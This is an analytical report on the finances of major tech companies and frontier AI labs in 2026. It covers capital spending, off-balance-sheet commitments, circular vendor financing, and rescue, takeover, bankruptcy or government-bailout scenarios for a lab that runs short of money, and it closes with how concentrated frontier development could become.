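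If all outside funding stopped, the companies could spend only what their operations brought in. At the rates in the table, Meta would have to cut capital expenditure by 6%, Alphabet by 18% and Amazon by 20%, while Microsoft wouldn't have to cut anything. Even after these cuts, Amazon could spend about $168 billion a year, well above its 2025 total, and Alphabet could spend about $169 billion, compared with about $91 billion in 2025.

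The companies would therefore lose planned growth before they lost anything they already had, but the loss could be large. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to reach $300 billion in 2027, while its operations brought in about $180 billion in the 12 months to September. If that amount grows by 13%, as it did over the first nine months of 2026, it will still be almost $100 billion less than the expected capital expenditure.

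This calculation assumes that the older businesses hold up, but advertising revenue usually falls in a recession. Growth in Google's search revenue had already slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Meta has also agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over the next decade in a settlement over the safety of young users, and in October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The $25 billion alone is about three quarters of what Meta's operations bring in each quarter, though the company plans to appeal.

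### Three trillion dollars of promises

Capital expenditure covers only part of what these companies have agreed to pay. They have also signed contracts that don't yet appear as debt on their balance sheets.

A common example is a lease on a data center that someone else is still building. Suppose Microsoft agrees in 2026 to rent one for $1 billion a year for 15 years, starting in 2028. Under accounting rules, the lease goes on the balance sheet only when it starts, so Microsoft reports no liability for it for two years. The payments total $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% they will be worth about $9.7 billion on the day the lease starts, because money due later is worth less than money due that day.

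Hyperscalers also sign take-or-pay contracts, for example with suppliers of chips and electricity. These contracts limit how quickly they can cut spending, just as take-or-pay contracts for computing power limit the labs.

A residual value guarantee works more like insurance. Suppose a small data center company borrows to buy $10 billion of chips, and the lender worries that the used chips will be worth little if the borrower fails. A larger company guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $4 billion after four years. If they then sell for $1.5 billion, the guarantor pays the missing $2.5 billion, and if they sell for $4 billion or more, it pays nothing. Used chips will probably be cheapest when demand for AI has disappointed, so the guarantor would tend to owe money when its own AI business was also doing badly.

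The Federal Reserve added up such obligations in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. These figures cover the four hyperscalers, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, and Oracle. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the debt on the seven companies' balance sheets to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

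The sum of the two figures, almost $4 trillion, is not a measure of what these companies owe. The Fed cautions that the larger figure is "not directly comparable" with debt, because it takes no account of when the payments fall due. It also includes guarantees that may never cost anything, and Barr described it as a potential maximum. Many of the payments will buy buildings, chips and power that the companies can use or rent out.

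Alphabet has disclosed the most detail. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that at the end of September Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that hadn't started. It had also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, some of which oblige it to pay the rent if a tenant doesn't. Together these sums equal more than six years of Alphabet's current cash from operations, although the payments stretch past 2031. Customers, including AI labs, had signed contracts to pay Alphabet $567.7 billion, but Alphabet will receive that money only if they can pay.

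Microsoft looks less exceptional once leases are counted too. It had $329.1 billion of data center leases that hadn't started, two and a half times as much as Alphabet, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Some depend on conditions that may not be met. Leasing spreads out payments that a company building its own data centers would make at the start, so Microsoft's free cash flow partly reflects a choice to pay later. It could still afford the leases. If they run for 15 years on average, they'll cost about $22 billion a year once all have begun, less than half of Microsoft's operating profit in the September quarter alone.

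These contracts could also make a squeeze worse. Data center developers use leases from strong companies to borrow for construction, and bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of that debt. Barr warned that opaque arrangements like these can deepen selloffs, because investors find it "hard to know where risk resides". Lenders might charge all the hyperscalers more if they can't tell what each one has guaranteed. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the guarantees often come on top of circular financing, so the Fed concluded that chipmakers and hyperscalers may be much more exposed to a downturn than their reported debts suggest.

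None of this would stop the four companies from paying for frontier research. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $19 billion a year on computing for research and future models. That is roughly 15% of Meta's yearly cash from operations, and a smaller share of the other three companies'. Most of the rest of a hyperscaler's AI spending goes to running models, serving cloud customers and preparing for future demand. In a squeeze, a hyperscaler could halve its construction and still have enough money for a research program like Anthropic's. Training costs may well rise several times over, but the companies could absorb a large increase.

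### Reasons to stop paying

Shareholders are the most obvious threat to a rich company's AI program. At Microsoft and Amazon each share carries one vote, so unhappy shareholders could in principle replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half at Alphabet. Other shareholders can't easily outvote them, but they can sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the share price falls. That makes it harder to keep staff, because technology companies pay employees partly in shares. Alphabet's stock compensation came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter. If its share price halved, it would have to issue twice as many shares, or make up the difference in cash, to give employees the same income.

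A company might also stop training its own models because, like SpaceX, it could earn more by renting out the chips. In the third quarter, Google Cloud had an operating margin of 36% and Amazon's cloud business had one of 39%. Both also have far more customers waiting for capacity than SpaceX does.

Cloud companies take a risk when they rent to only a few AI labs. In October 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts that the company was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated. "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability," he added, because that would set Microsoft apart in the long run (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). He said this when money was plentiful, but the reasoning would also hold in a squeeze, when a cloud company that depended on a few large labs could lose much of its revenue at once.

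#### Meta in 2022 and now

Meta's cutbacks in 2022 show that shareholders can press even a profitable company to spend less. Its revenue had begun to fall for the first time, while it was spending heavily on data centers and on Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. In October the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter urging Meta to cut its staff costs by at least 20% and its capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year. Two days later, Meta reported quarterly free cash flow of only $173 million and said it might spend as much as $39 billion on capital projects in 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day and lost almost two thirds of their value over the year.

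Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore all this, but announced 11,000 job cuts in November and another 10,000 the following March. Meta also redesigned its data centers to make them cheaper. Its capital expenditure fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023.

Shareholders could make Meta spend less, but Zuckerberg still decided which projects to protect. Many shareholders wanted cuts to virtual reality, and Gerstner had asked Meta to limit its spending there, yet Reality Labs' operating loss grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. Meta also released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023, between the two rounds of layoffs.

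By late 2026, AI had become the project Meta protected, and the company was moving money from Reality Labs to fund it. Free cash flow was lower than in the 2022 quarter that had alarmed investors, and Meta planned to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects that year, more than four times as much as in 2022. Its shares still rose more than 5% after the results, most likely because revenue had grown by 26%, whereas it had fallen by 4% in the 2022 quarter.

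Shareholders therefore seem to tolerate very high spending as long as the main business is growing quickly. When Alphabet's search growth disappointed investors a week later, its shares fell by more than 11%, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Alphabet kept its spending plans anyway.

Meta's current spending is limited evidence that it would keep paying in a funding squeeze, because shareholders haven't yet pressed it to stop. If its advertising revenue fell again, Zuckerberg would probably cut spending somewhere, as he did in 2022. But he has put AI at the center of the company's strategy, so leaving the frontier would mean giving up that strategy.

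### Which of them have frontier models of their own

Google clearly has reason to keep paying for frontier AI development. Its Gemini models compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google uses them throughout its products. It also has a search business to defend. One investor Gerut quotes fears that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise", meaning that people may ask a chatbot instead of searching Google. If Google stopped developing Gemini, it would either lose those users to competitors or have to buy their models.

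Meta's claim to be a frontier developer is recent. In October 2026 it launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's results (Meta (2026)). The description is Meta's own, but it implies that the company's earlier models weren't at the frontier. The Llama 4 models of April 2025 were disappointing. On LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, an experimental version came second, while the version people could download ranked 32nd. Meta has shown that it will spend heavily to catch up, but one model doesn't show that it can stay at the frontier as its competitors improve.

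Microsoft began building its own large models later because it relied on OpenAI. It released a preview of its first large in-house language model, MAI-1, in August 2025, and the model entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place. That October, a new agreement gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and allowed it to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. Microsoft is therefore free to become a full frontier developer and has the money to do so, but it has less need to than Google does because it can sell products built on OpenAI's models.

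Amazon trains models too, but it earns far more from hosting other developers' models. Customers use its Bedrock service to run models from many developers, and the volume of text Bedrock processes grew almost 17-fold in a year. The recently added models listed in Amazon's third-quarter results all come from other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon could give up frontier training and keep almost all of its current AI revenue, as long as other developers kept supplying good models.

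The hyperscalers' money therefore protects frontier development less than their accounts suggest. Google is rich and committed to its own frontier model, and Meta is trying to reach the same position. Microsoft and Amazon could comfortably survive a squeeze but still cut or stop their own frontier research.

### What each would cut first

Chips are the quickest large item to cut, because a company can order fewer next year unless it has already committed to buy them, while a half-finished data center is harder to abandon. Alphabet planned to put about 60% of its 2026 capital expenditure into servers and the rest into data centers and networking, according to S&P Global (2026). About half of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2025 went on "short-lived assets" such as chips, CIO Dive reported. However, frontier training needs new chips, so cutting chip orders would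 weaken a company's models sooner than postponing buildings that won't open until 2029.

Alphabet doesn't have enough computing power, so it has been renting some from other cloud companies at a higher cost than running its own. In a funding squeeze, it would probably give up this rented capacity first, as far as its contracts allow. Next it could postpone new data centers and slow the growth of its cloud business. It would probably cut Gemini last because its search business may depend on it.

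Meta would probably cut spending on Reality Labs first, as it is already doing, and then cut staff, as it did in 2022. After that it could rent less outside computing capacity and delay data centers. Meta has no cloud business comparable to those of the other three, so it would have more trouble renting out spare computing power. That gives it a reason to keep using its chips for its own models, but also leaves it more exposed if advertising revenue falls.

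Amazon would probably cut spending on its satellites and warehouse robots early. In AI, its own large models look more vulnerable than the data centers it rents out. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, expects the cloud business to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years, and canceling data centers would put that growth at risk. Canceling a frontier model would save much less money but would lose Amazon few customers.

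Microsoft could begin by suspending share repurchases, without affecting its AI work. It could also keep spending below plan. It had forecast $190 billion for calendar 2026, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*, but had spent only about $118 billion by the end of September. To reach the forecast, it would have to spend $72 billion in the last three months, 59% more than in the previous quarter. If it needed deeper cuts, it would have to weigh funding its own frontier models against funding data centers that already have paying customers. Nadella's comments suggest that Microsoft would try to keep the models, partly so that it doesn't depend on OpenAI. If a squeeze weakened OpenAI, Microsoft would have more reason to fund its own models, and might even spend more on them while cutting elsewhere.

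## Rescue, takeover or closure: what happens to a lab that runs short

To avoid closing, a lab that runs short of money would probably start with measures its own managers can take, then turn to those that need the agreement of suppliers, investors, regulators or a judge. It could also take these steps in a different order, or several at once.

| Step | Who decides | What happens to the models and staff |
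| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower hiring and training | The lab's managers | Current models stay on sale, and the next one is later or smaller |
| Renegotiated computing contracts | The lab and each supplier | Staff stay, but researchers may get less computing power |
| Selling shares at a lower valuation | The lab's board and the new investors | Work continues, though employees' shares lose value |
| New money from a supplier | The supplier's managers and the lab's board | Work continues, with more dependence on that supplier |
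| Sale of the company | Both boards, the lab's shareholders and competition authorities | The buyer gets the models and chooses which teams to keep |
| Bankruptcy | A judge, after hearing the creditors | The lab reorganizes and carries on, or sells its models while its staff leave |

### Delaying contracts and selling cheaper shares

A lab that runs short of money can freeze hiring within days. But cutting back its training runs saves little if it has to pay for the chips anyway, so it would soon have to negotiate with its suppliers.

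Anthropic's contracts suggest that a lab and its cloud supplier might agree to delay new data centers. Besides the $121.3 billion it owes Google, Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), these take-or-pay sums fall due only as the supplier delivers the capacity. If Google finished a data center a year late, Anthropic would start paying for it later and Google would save on construction, so both might want a delay in a squeeze. Capacity that is already running is harder to renegotiate, since the supplier has already paid for the chips.

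Anthropic has few ways to leave these three contracts without its suppliers' consent. It can end each one if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver them. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a tracker of computing deals.

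A listed company can sell shares at a reduced price more easily than a private one. Anthropic can offer new shares at the market price on almost any trading day, while OpenAI has to negotiate a price with a few large investors. A low share price makes it harder for either lab to keep its staff.

### Circular financing: how Amazon's money comes back

If ordinary investors refuse, a lab can turn to the companies that sell it computing power, many of which are already investors. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, through notes that convert into shares. Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon counts those payments as revenue. When new investors value Anthropic more highly, Amazon also records a gain on its stake. According to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), these gains came to $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter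 of 2026. That is about twice what Amazon had invested by the end of 2025.

Suppose Amazon invests another $1 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gets its $1 billion back and reports it as revenue. At its cloud division's operating margin of 39%, $390 million of that is operating profit. If the new stake then doubles in value, Amazon also reports a $1 billion gain. Its accounts look much better, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

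The real arrangement is less circular than this. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, as Almazora reported. Even if Anthropic spent the full $33 billion on Amazon's cloud, that would cover only 30% of the $110 billion it owes Amazon. The rest has to come from customers, who paid Anthropic $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or from other investors.

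OpenAI has relied more on investors' money to pay its main supplier. In 2025 it had $34 billion of costs and $13.07 billion of revenue, and about half of the costs went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. The Microsoft costs alone therefore exceeded OpenAI's revenue. Much of the difference came from other investors, so Microsoft was receiving their money as well as some of its own.

The October 2026 bulletin *Circular relationships among AI firms*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, measured how common such arrangements are. It examined 972 investment relationships involving 1,246 firms. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that 55.2% of the investment AI firms received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. In 16.1% of the deals between AI firms, one party also supplied the other. These deals made up 46.4% of the value, so they were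 on average about four and a half times as large as the other deals.

If the 55.2% is also a share of value, about a quarter of all investment in AI firms came from a supplier or customer (55.2% × 46.4% = 25.6%), which is still a large share.

Circular deals can hide weak demand, as they did in the late 1990s, when startups bought each other's services to make their growth look faster. Paulo Carvao, a Harvard researcher quoted in Asia Times, sees a resemblance but points out that today's AI firms have real products and customers. Outsiders also often can't see the deals' terms. In its annual report in June, the BIS warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). If a borrower fails and two lenders both expect to seize the same chips, at least one will lose more than it planned for.

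The gains also distort profits when they stop. Amazon's cloud division earned 55% more operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the company's net income fell by 2.4%, mainly because Amazon had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025 (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026).

### How much suppliers depend on the two labs

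Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that the cloud companies' revenues increasingly depend on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) puts the total obligations around the industry at more than $4.6 trillion. Most of the individual figures hold up, but the total is misleading.

Zitron puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's latest quarterly revenue at about 11%. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's filing confirms this, with OpenAI bringing in $10 billion, more than Xbox or search advertising. Zitron's figure of $895 billion for Anthropic's commitments matches the company's prospectus as of early November. He counts more than $435 billion of this as impossible to cancel, and AIStockWire puts the amount at $441.7 billion.

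Zitron cites an estimate by The Information that OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract. OpenAI's contracts with the three companies in AIStockWire's tracker come to about $688 billion: $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft and roughly $138 billion for Amazon. The two figures are only 4% apart, but neither comes from accounts that OpenAI has published.

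The $4.6 trillion total adds the labs' commitments to the more than $3 trillion in commitments and guarantees that the Federal Reserve counted at their suppliers. But the labs owe much of their share to those same suppliers, so the total counts some money twice. If Anthropic promises Google $10 billion, and Google promises a builder $8 billion for the data center Anthropic will use, Zitron's method counts $18 billion. If Anthropic then pays nothing, Google still owes the builder only $8 billion. The BIS bulletin doesn't support the total either, because it covers investments firms have already made, not payments they still owe.

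The labs' share of contracted future revenue is a better measure of how exposed each cloud company is.

| Company | Contracted future revenue | Owed by OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | About $295 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $578 billion | About $248 billion | 43% |
| Alphabet | $568 billion | At least $121 billion | 21% |

Microsoft's total comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and Amazon's from its October earnings call. The shares are rough because the labs have already used some of the computing power in these contracts, which makes the first two shares too high, and because Alphabet's share leaves out anything OpenAI owes Google. Microsoft said in January that OpenAI made up about 45% of its total, then $625 billion.

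### Whether suppliers would rescue a lab or suffer with it

Some people infer from these figures that suppliers would have to rescue a failing lab because they couldn't afford to lose it, while others think the lab's failure would hurt its suppliers too badly for them to rescue anyone.

Microsoft could afford to lose OpenAI. If it lost the $10 billion of quarterly revenue it gets from OpenAI and saved nothing on costs, its operating income would fall from $45.9 billion to $35.9 billion, slightly below the $38.0 billion it earned a year earlier. Covering OpenAI's entire adjusted operating loss would cost $10.9 billion a quarter, more than the revenue Microsoft would keep, so the revenue alone wouldn't justify a full rescue.

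Microsoft has other reasons to help. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, though later share sales have reduced that percentage. Even a 20% stake would be worth $80 billion if OpenAI were valued at $400 billion. Microsoft also wouldn't have to cover the whole loss, because OpenAI could cut its costs and other investors might contribute.

Suppliers can help more cheaply than ordinary investors can. If Microsoft accepted OpenAI shares instead of cash for $10 billion of computing power, OpenAI would save $10 billion in cash. Microsoft would give up that payment, but providing the service costs it less than $10 billion, and it has already bought most of the chips. Computing power is nearly as good as cash for a lab that spends more on it than on anything else.

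Amazon has already agreed to something similar. capefearadvisors describes a credit facility that opens to Anthropic in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing. Now that Anthropic is listed, Amazon receives ordinary shares in return for any money Anthropic draws. Google may have less freedom to help in this way, because a contract limits its stake in Anthropic to 15% and it already held about 14% in June. It could still lend money or let Anthropic pay late.

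Having several suppliers gives a lab more possible rescuers, but each may wait for another to act. Anthropic runs its models on the three largest clouds, owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a funding announcement published by its investor GIC, a Singaporean state fund, it called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Amazon would therefore be the most natural rescuer, and Google and Microsoft would benefit from the rescue without having to pay for it.

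In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, where it is the only chip supplier, Lee reports. If OpenAI were about to miss a payment, Nvidia might prefer to lend it the money rather than pay out on the guarantee, since a loan could also keep OpenAI buying chips. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia could face claims on the guarantee while its chip sales and the value of its stakes in AI companies were also falling. Its shareholdings, including those stakes, grew from $35.1 billion in January to $93.9 billion in July.

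Supplier support can fail, as it did in the telecom crash of 2001. The equipment maker Lucent had financed a young network company, Winstar, which used the money to buy Lucent's equipment. By that spring Lucent was in serious trouble itself and refused Winstar a further payment of about $90 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April, and another company bought most of its business that December for less than $50 million. The BIS names this kind of vendor financing as a precedent for today's deals. The comparison fits Oracle and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave better than it fits Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have much larger profits from other businesses than Lucent did. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in AIStockWire's tracker comes from OpenAI, and Oracle already has heavy debts.

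Investors already treat some suppliers' fortunes as tied to OpenAI's. On October 8, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than investors had heard, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the difference came from how investors had adjusted the figure to compare it with Anthropic's, not from lost sales. The report may not have caused the falls, but if it did, real trouble at OpenAI would probably hit these companies much harder.

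A rescue is therefore most likely when investors stop funding AI but customers keep buying it. The lab would still have a valuable business, and the large cloud companies could fund a rescue from their other profits. They would also struggle to find another tenant for so much capacity, since other labs would be short of money too. If customers stopped buying, a supplier would need its largest tenants even more, but would have less money to support them and less reason to expect repayment. If only one lab were in trouble while demand stayed strong, its supplier might rent the chips to a competitor instead.

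Shareholders could also object. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading following its October results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using, according to D'Innocenzio. A large rescue would add to that worry unless Amazon cut spending elsewhere.

### Buying the company, or only its people

If suppliers won't support an independent lab, one of them may still want to buy it, or at least hire its researchers. Three deals in 2024 had much of the effect of a takeover, although no company was bought.

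- In March, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer that investors had valued at $4 billion the year before. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection carried on with a new chief executive and turned to business software.
- In June, Amazon hired the chief executive and many of the staff of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology. Adept explained that continuing to build its own large models would have meant spending a great deal of effort on raising money.
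- In August, Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI, who had previously worked there, along with some of its researchers. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion, including for a license. Character.AI kept most of its staff but moved toward using models from other developers.

None of the three startups went bankrupt, but all stopped competing to build leading general-purpose models. Investors received money through the license fees, and the buyers avoided taking on whole companies. Such deals are easier in California, where courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

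OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff to Microsoft in November 2023. After its board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board brought Altman back within days. OpenAI is far larger now, and a company that hired its researchers wouldn't get its 1.2 billion weekly users or its computing contracts, though a buyer interested mainly in research might not want the contracts.

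Competition law can apply to a deal even if the companies call it a license. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, but a company that wanted to take over OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't rely on that reasoning.

American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Google would face the strongest objection to buying OpenAI or Anthropic, because Gemini competes directly with ChatGPT and Claude. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Microsoft and Amazon have weaker models, but could restrict a lab's models to their own clouds after buying it. Regulators would have reason to worry about the effect on both competing labs and the cloud companies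 that now sell those models. European authorities could object too.

A lab in distress could invoke the failing-firm defense, which lets courts allow an otherwise illegal merger if the company would probably leave the market anyway. In a 1969 case, the Supreme Court required evidence that the company was close to failure, had little prospect of recovering through bankruptcy and had no other suitable buyer. OpenAI would struggle to meet these conditions. It has about $10 billion in quarterly revenue and might do well if a bankruptcy court freed it from some of its contracts. Gulf investors might also bid, although the US government could block a foreign purchase on national security grounds.

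A takeover can also take too long to save a lab. Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard took 21 months, largely because regulators opposed it. A lab with six months of cash can't wait that long unless the buyer lends it money. Governments can approve deals faster in a crisis. In 2008 the British government approved Lloyds TSB's takeover of the bank HBOS within weeks, overriding competition concerns to protect financial stability.

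### What bankruptcy would do to a lab

Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code stops most creditors from collecting while a company reorganizes. The managers usually stay in charge, but they need a judge's approval for major decisions. The company can take out new loans that rank ahead of its older debts. The old shareholders often lose their entire investment.

The most valuable bankruptcy power for an AI lab would be the right to reject contracts. If a lab rejected a $50 billion take-or-pay contract, the supplier could claim damages but would share whatever money was available with the other unsecured creditors. For the lease of a building, such as a data center, the law limits the claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. A lab with good revenue but commitments it can't meet could therefore leave bankruptcy in much better financial shape. Suppliers know this, which gives the lab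 some bargaining power before it files. Lenders' losses would vary, since some have guarantees from companies such as Broadcom.

Bankruptcy could still destroy a lab, because its best researchers can resign and its customers might switch to another model if they doubted the service would continue. The lab could then sell its model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, to the highest acceptable bidder. The buyer might get a powerful model without the people who knew its weaknesses and maintained its safeguards. Companies that had licensed the lab's technology could generally keep using it, so OpenAI's bankruptcy probably wouldn't end Microsoft's access to its models.

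### A government rescue

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested the federal government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. Lenders would charge less interest if the government promised to repay them when a borrower couldn't. After heavy criticism, Friar said OpenAI wasn't seeking such a guarantee, and Altman wrote that the company didn't want one for its data centers and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions. However, OpenAI had asked the government the previous month to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centers, which would lower their cost without a bailout.

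David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace one that failed. This is a good argument against rescuing a single badly run lab, but it is weaker if a squeeze hits several labs at once or if the failure spreads to lenders. The BIS thinks an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as severely as the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

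Governments can also change their minds quickly. In September 2008 American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress has since barred the Fed from making emergency loans to rescue a single failing company. The Fed can still lend through programs open to many borrowers, which might calm credit markets without saving a particular lab. A direct rescue would probably need money from Congress.

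The main argument for a government rescue is national security. Officials might want to keep an important research team together, maintain services that government agencies use, or stop a foreign buyer from getting the models. The main argument against is that labs and their suppliers would take bigger risks if they expected taxpayers to cover their losses. A rescue would also help a company that had overspent compete against more careful ones.

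The rescue of General Motors in 2009 suggests how a government could save a lab without protecting its investors. The US Treasury put about $50 billion into the company, which emerged from bankruptcy as a new business after 40 days. The old shareholders lost almost everything, and the government became the majority owner. The Treasury eventually lost about $11 billion. A similar rescue could preserve a lab's team and models, and the government could attach safety conditions to the money. But it would then own a company that it was also supposed to regulate, and might be reluctant to slow the lab down while trying to recover the public's money.

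## How many frontier developers would remain

If a lab fails, the number of frontier developers may not fall for long, because a new company could take its place. The prediction that a squeeze would leave only two or three developers therefore rests on three claims:

1. Frontier development costs more than all but a few companies can pay from their own income.
2. A squeeze removes the developers that depend on outside money.
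3. No new developers replace them.

The company accounts of late 2026 confirm that the costs are enormous, but they don't confirm that a squeeze would remove exactly the companies that need outside money. For example, Anthropic has a large reserve, while Amazon could afford a frontier model but has less reason to pay for one. Whether newcomers would appear is the hardest question to judge. If they did, a fall in the number of competitors through failure, merger or withdrawal might last only a few years.

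### Why the costs favor a few companies

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. A company pays a large fixed cost to develop a model, however many customers it has, and then relatively little to serve each one.

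Suppose development costs $10 billion a year and serving a customer costs $20 a year. The average cost per customer depends heavily on the developer's size:

100 million customers: $100 + $20 = $120

500 million customers: $20 + $20 = $40

If the larger developer charges $50, it makes a profit, but the smaller one would lose $70 per customer. A developer can also use one model for many purposes, such as writing code and planning holidays, so it can enter a new business without paying for a second model. Newcomers also have to compete for scarce chips and researchers. Vipra and Korinek expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among the developers behind them.

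The market has since become more crowded, although costs have risen enormously. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost more than $100 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 figure also covers experiments and serving customers, so the two aren't directly comparable. In 2023, OpenAI was the clear leader, with Google close behind and Anthropic a smaller competitor. Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI, and xAI and Meta also compete at the frontier. Inflection, which Vipra and Korinek listed among the leading labs, no longer does.

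This doesn't refute their argument, because investors supplied money as fast as costs rose. A squeeze would take that money away. Anthropic's spending also fits the cost structure they described, because most of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 went to research and future models rather than to serving customers. OpenAI fits less well, since it split its computing power about equally between these two uses in 2025.

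Frontier AI development could also become more concentrated in a few companies without a squeeze. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Both companies rely on outside money for that growth, so a squeeze could slow it and leave more chips for others.

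### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. Six equal developers have 16.67% each, and three have 33.33% each:

6 × 16.67² = 1,667

3 × 33.33² = 3,333

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration. American competition authorities generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

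Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (about 28% of the five developers' total), Google DeepMind 1.58 million (26%), Anthropic 1.19 million (19%), Meta's AI lab 1.00 million (16%) and xAI 0.62 million (10%).

| What the index measures | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
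| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used by the five developers, December 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone, third quarter of 2026 | 5,333 | 1.9 |

The revenue index is higher mainly because it leaves out three of the companies. Google and Meta use their models inside search, advertising and social media, and don't report the models' revenue separately. Adding a hypothetical $5 billion a quarter for Gemini would lower the index to about 4,040. Revenue also misses some of the demand for OpenAI's models. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

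Computing power is a better guide to who can train frontier models, though the estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between Gemini, cloud customers and advertising. This uncertainty barely affects the index, which would be about 2,450 at the top of that range. The age of the estimates may matter more, because they predate SpaceX's rental of a large data center to Anthropic.

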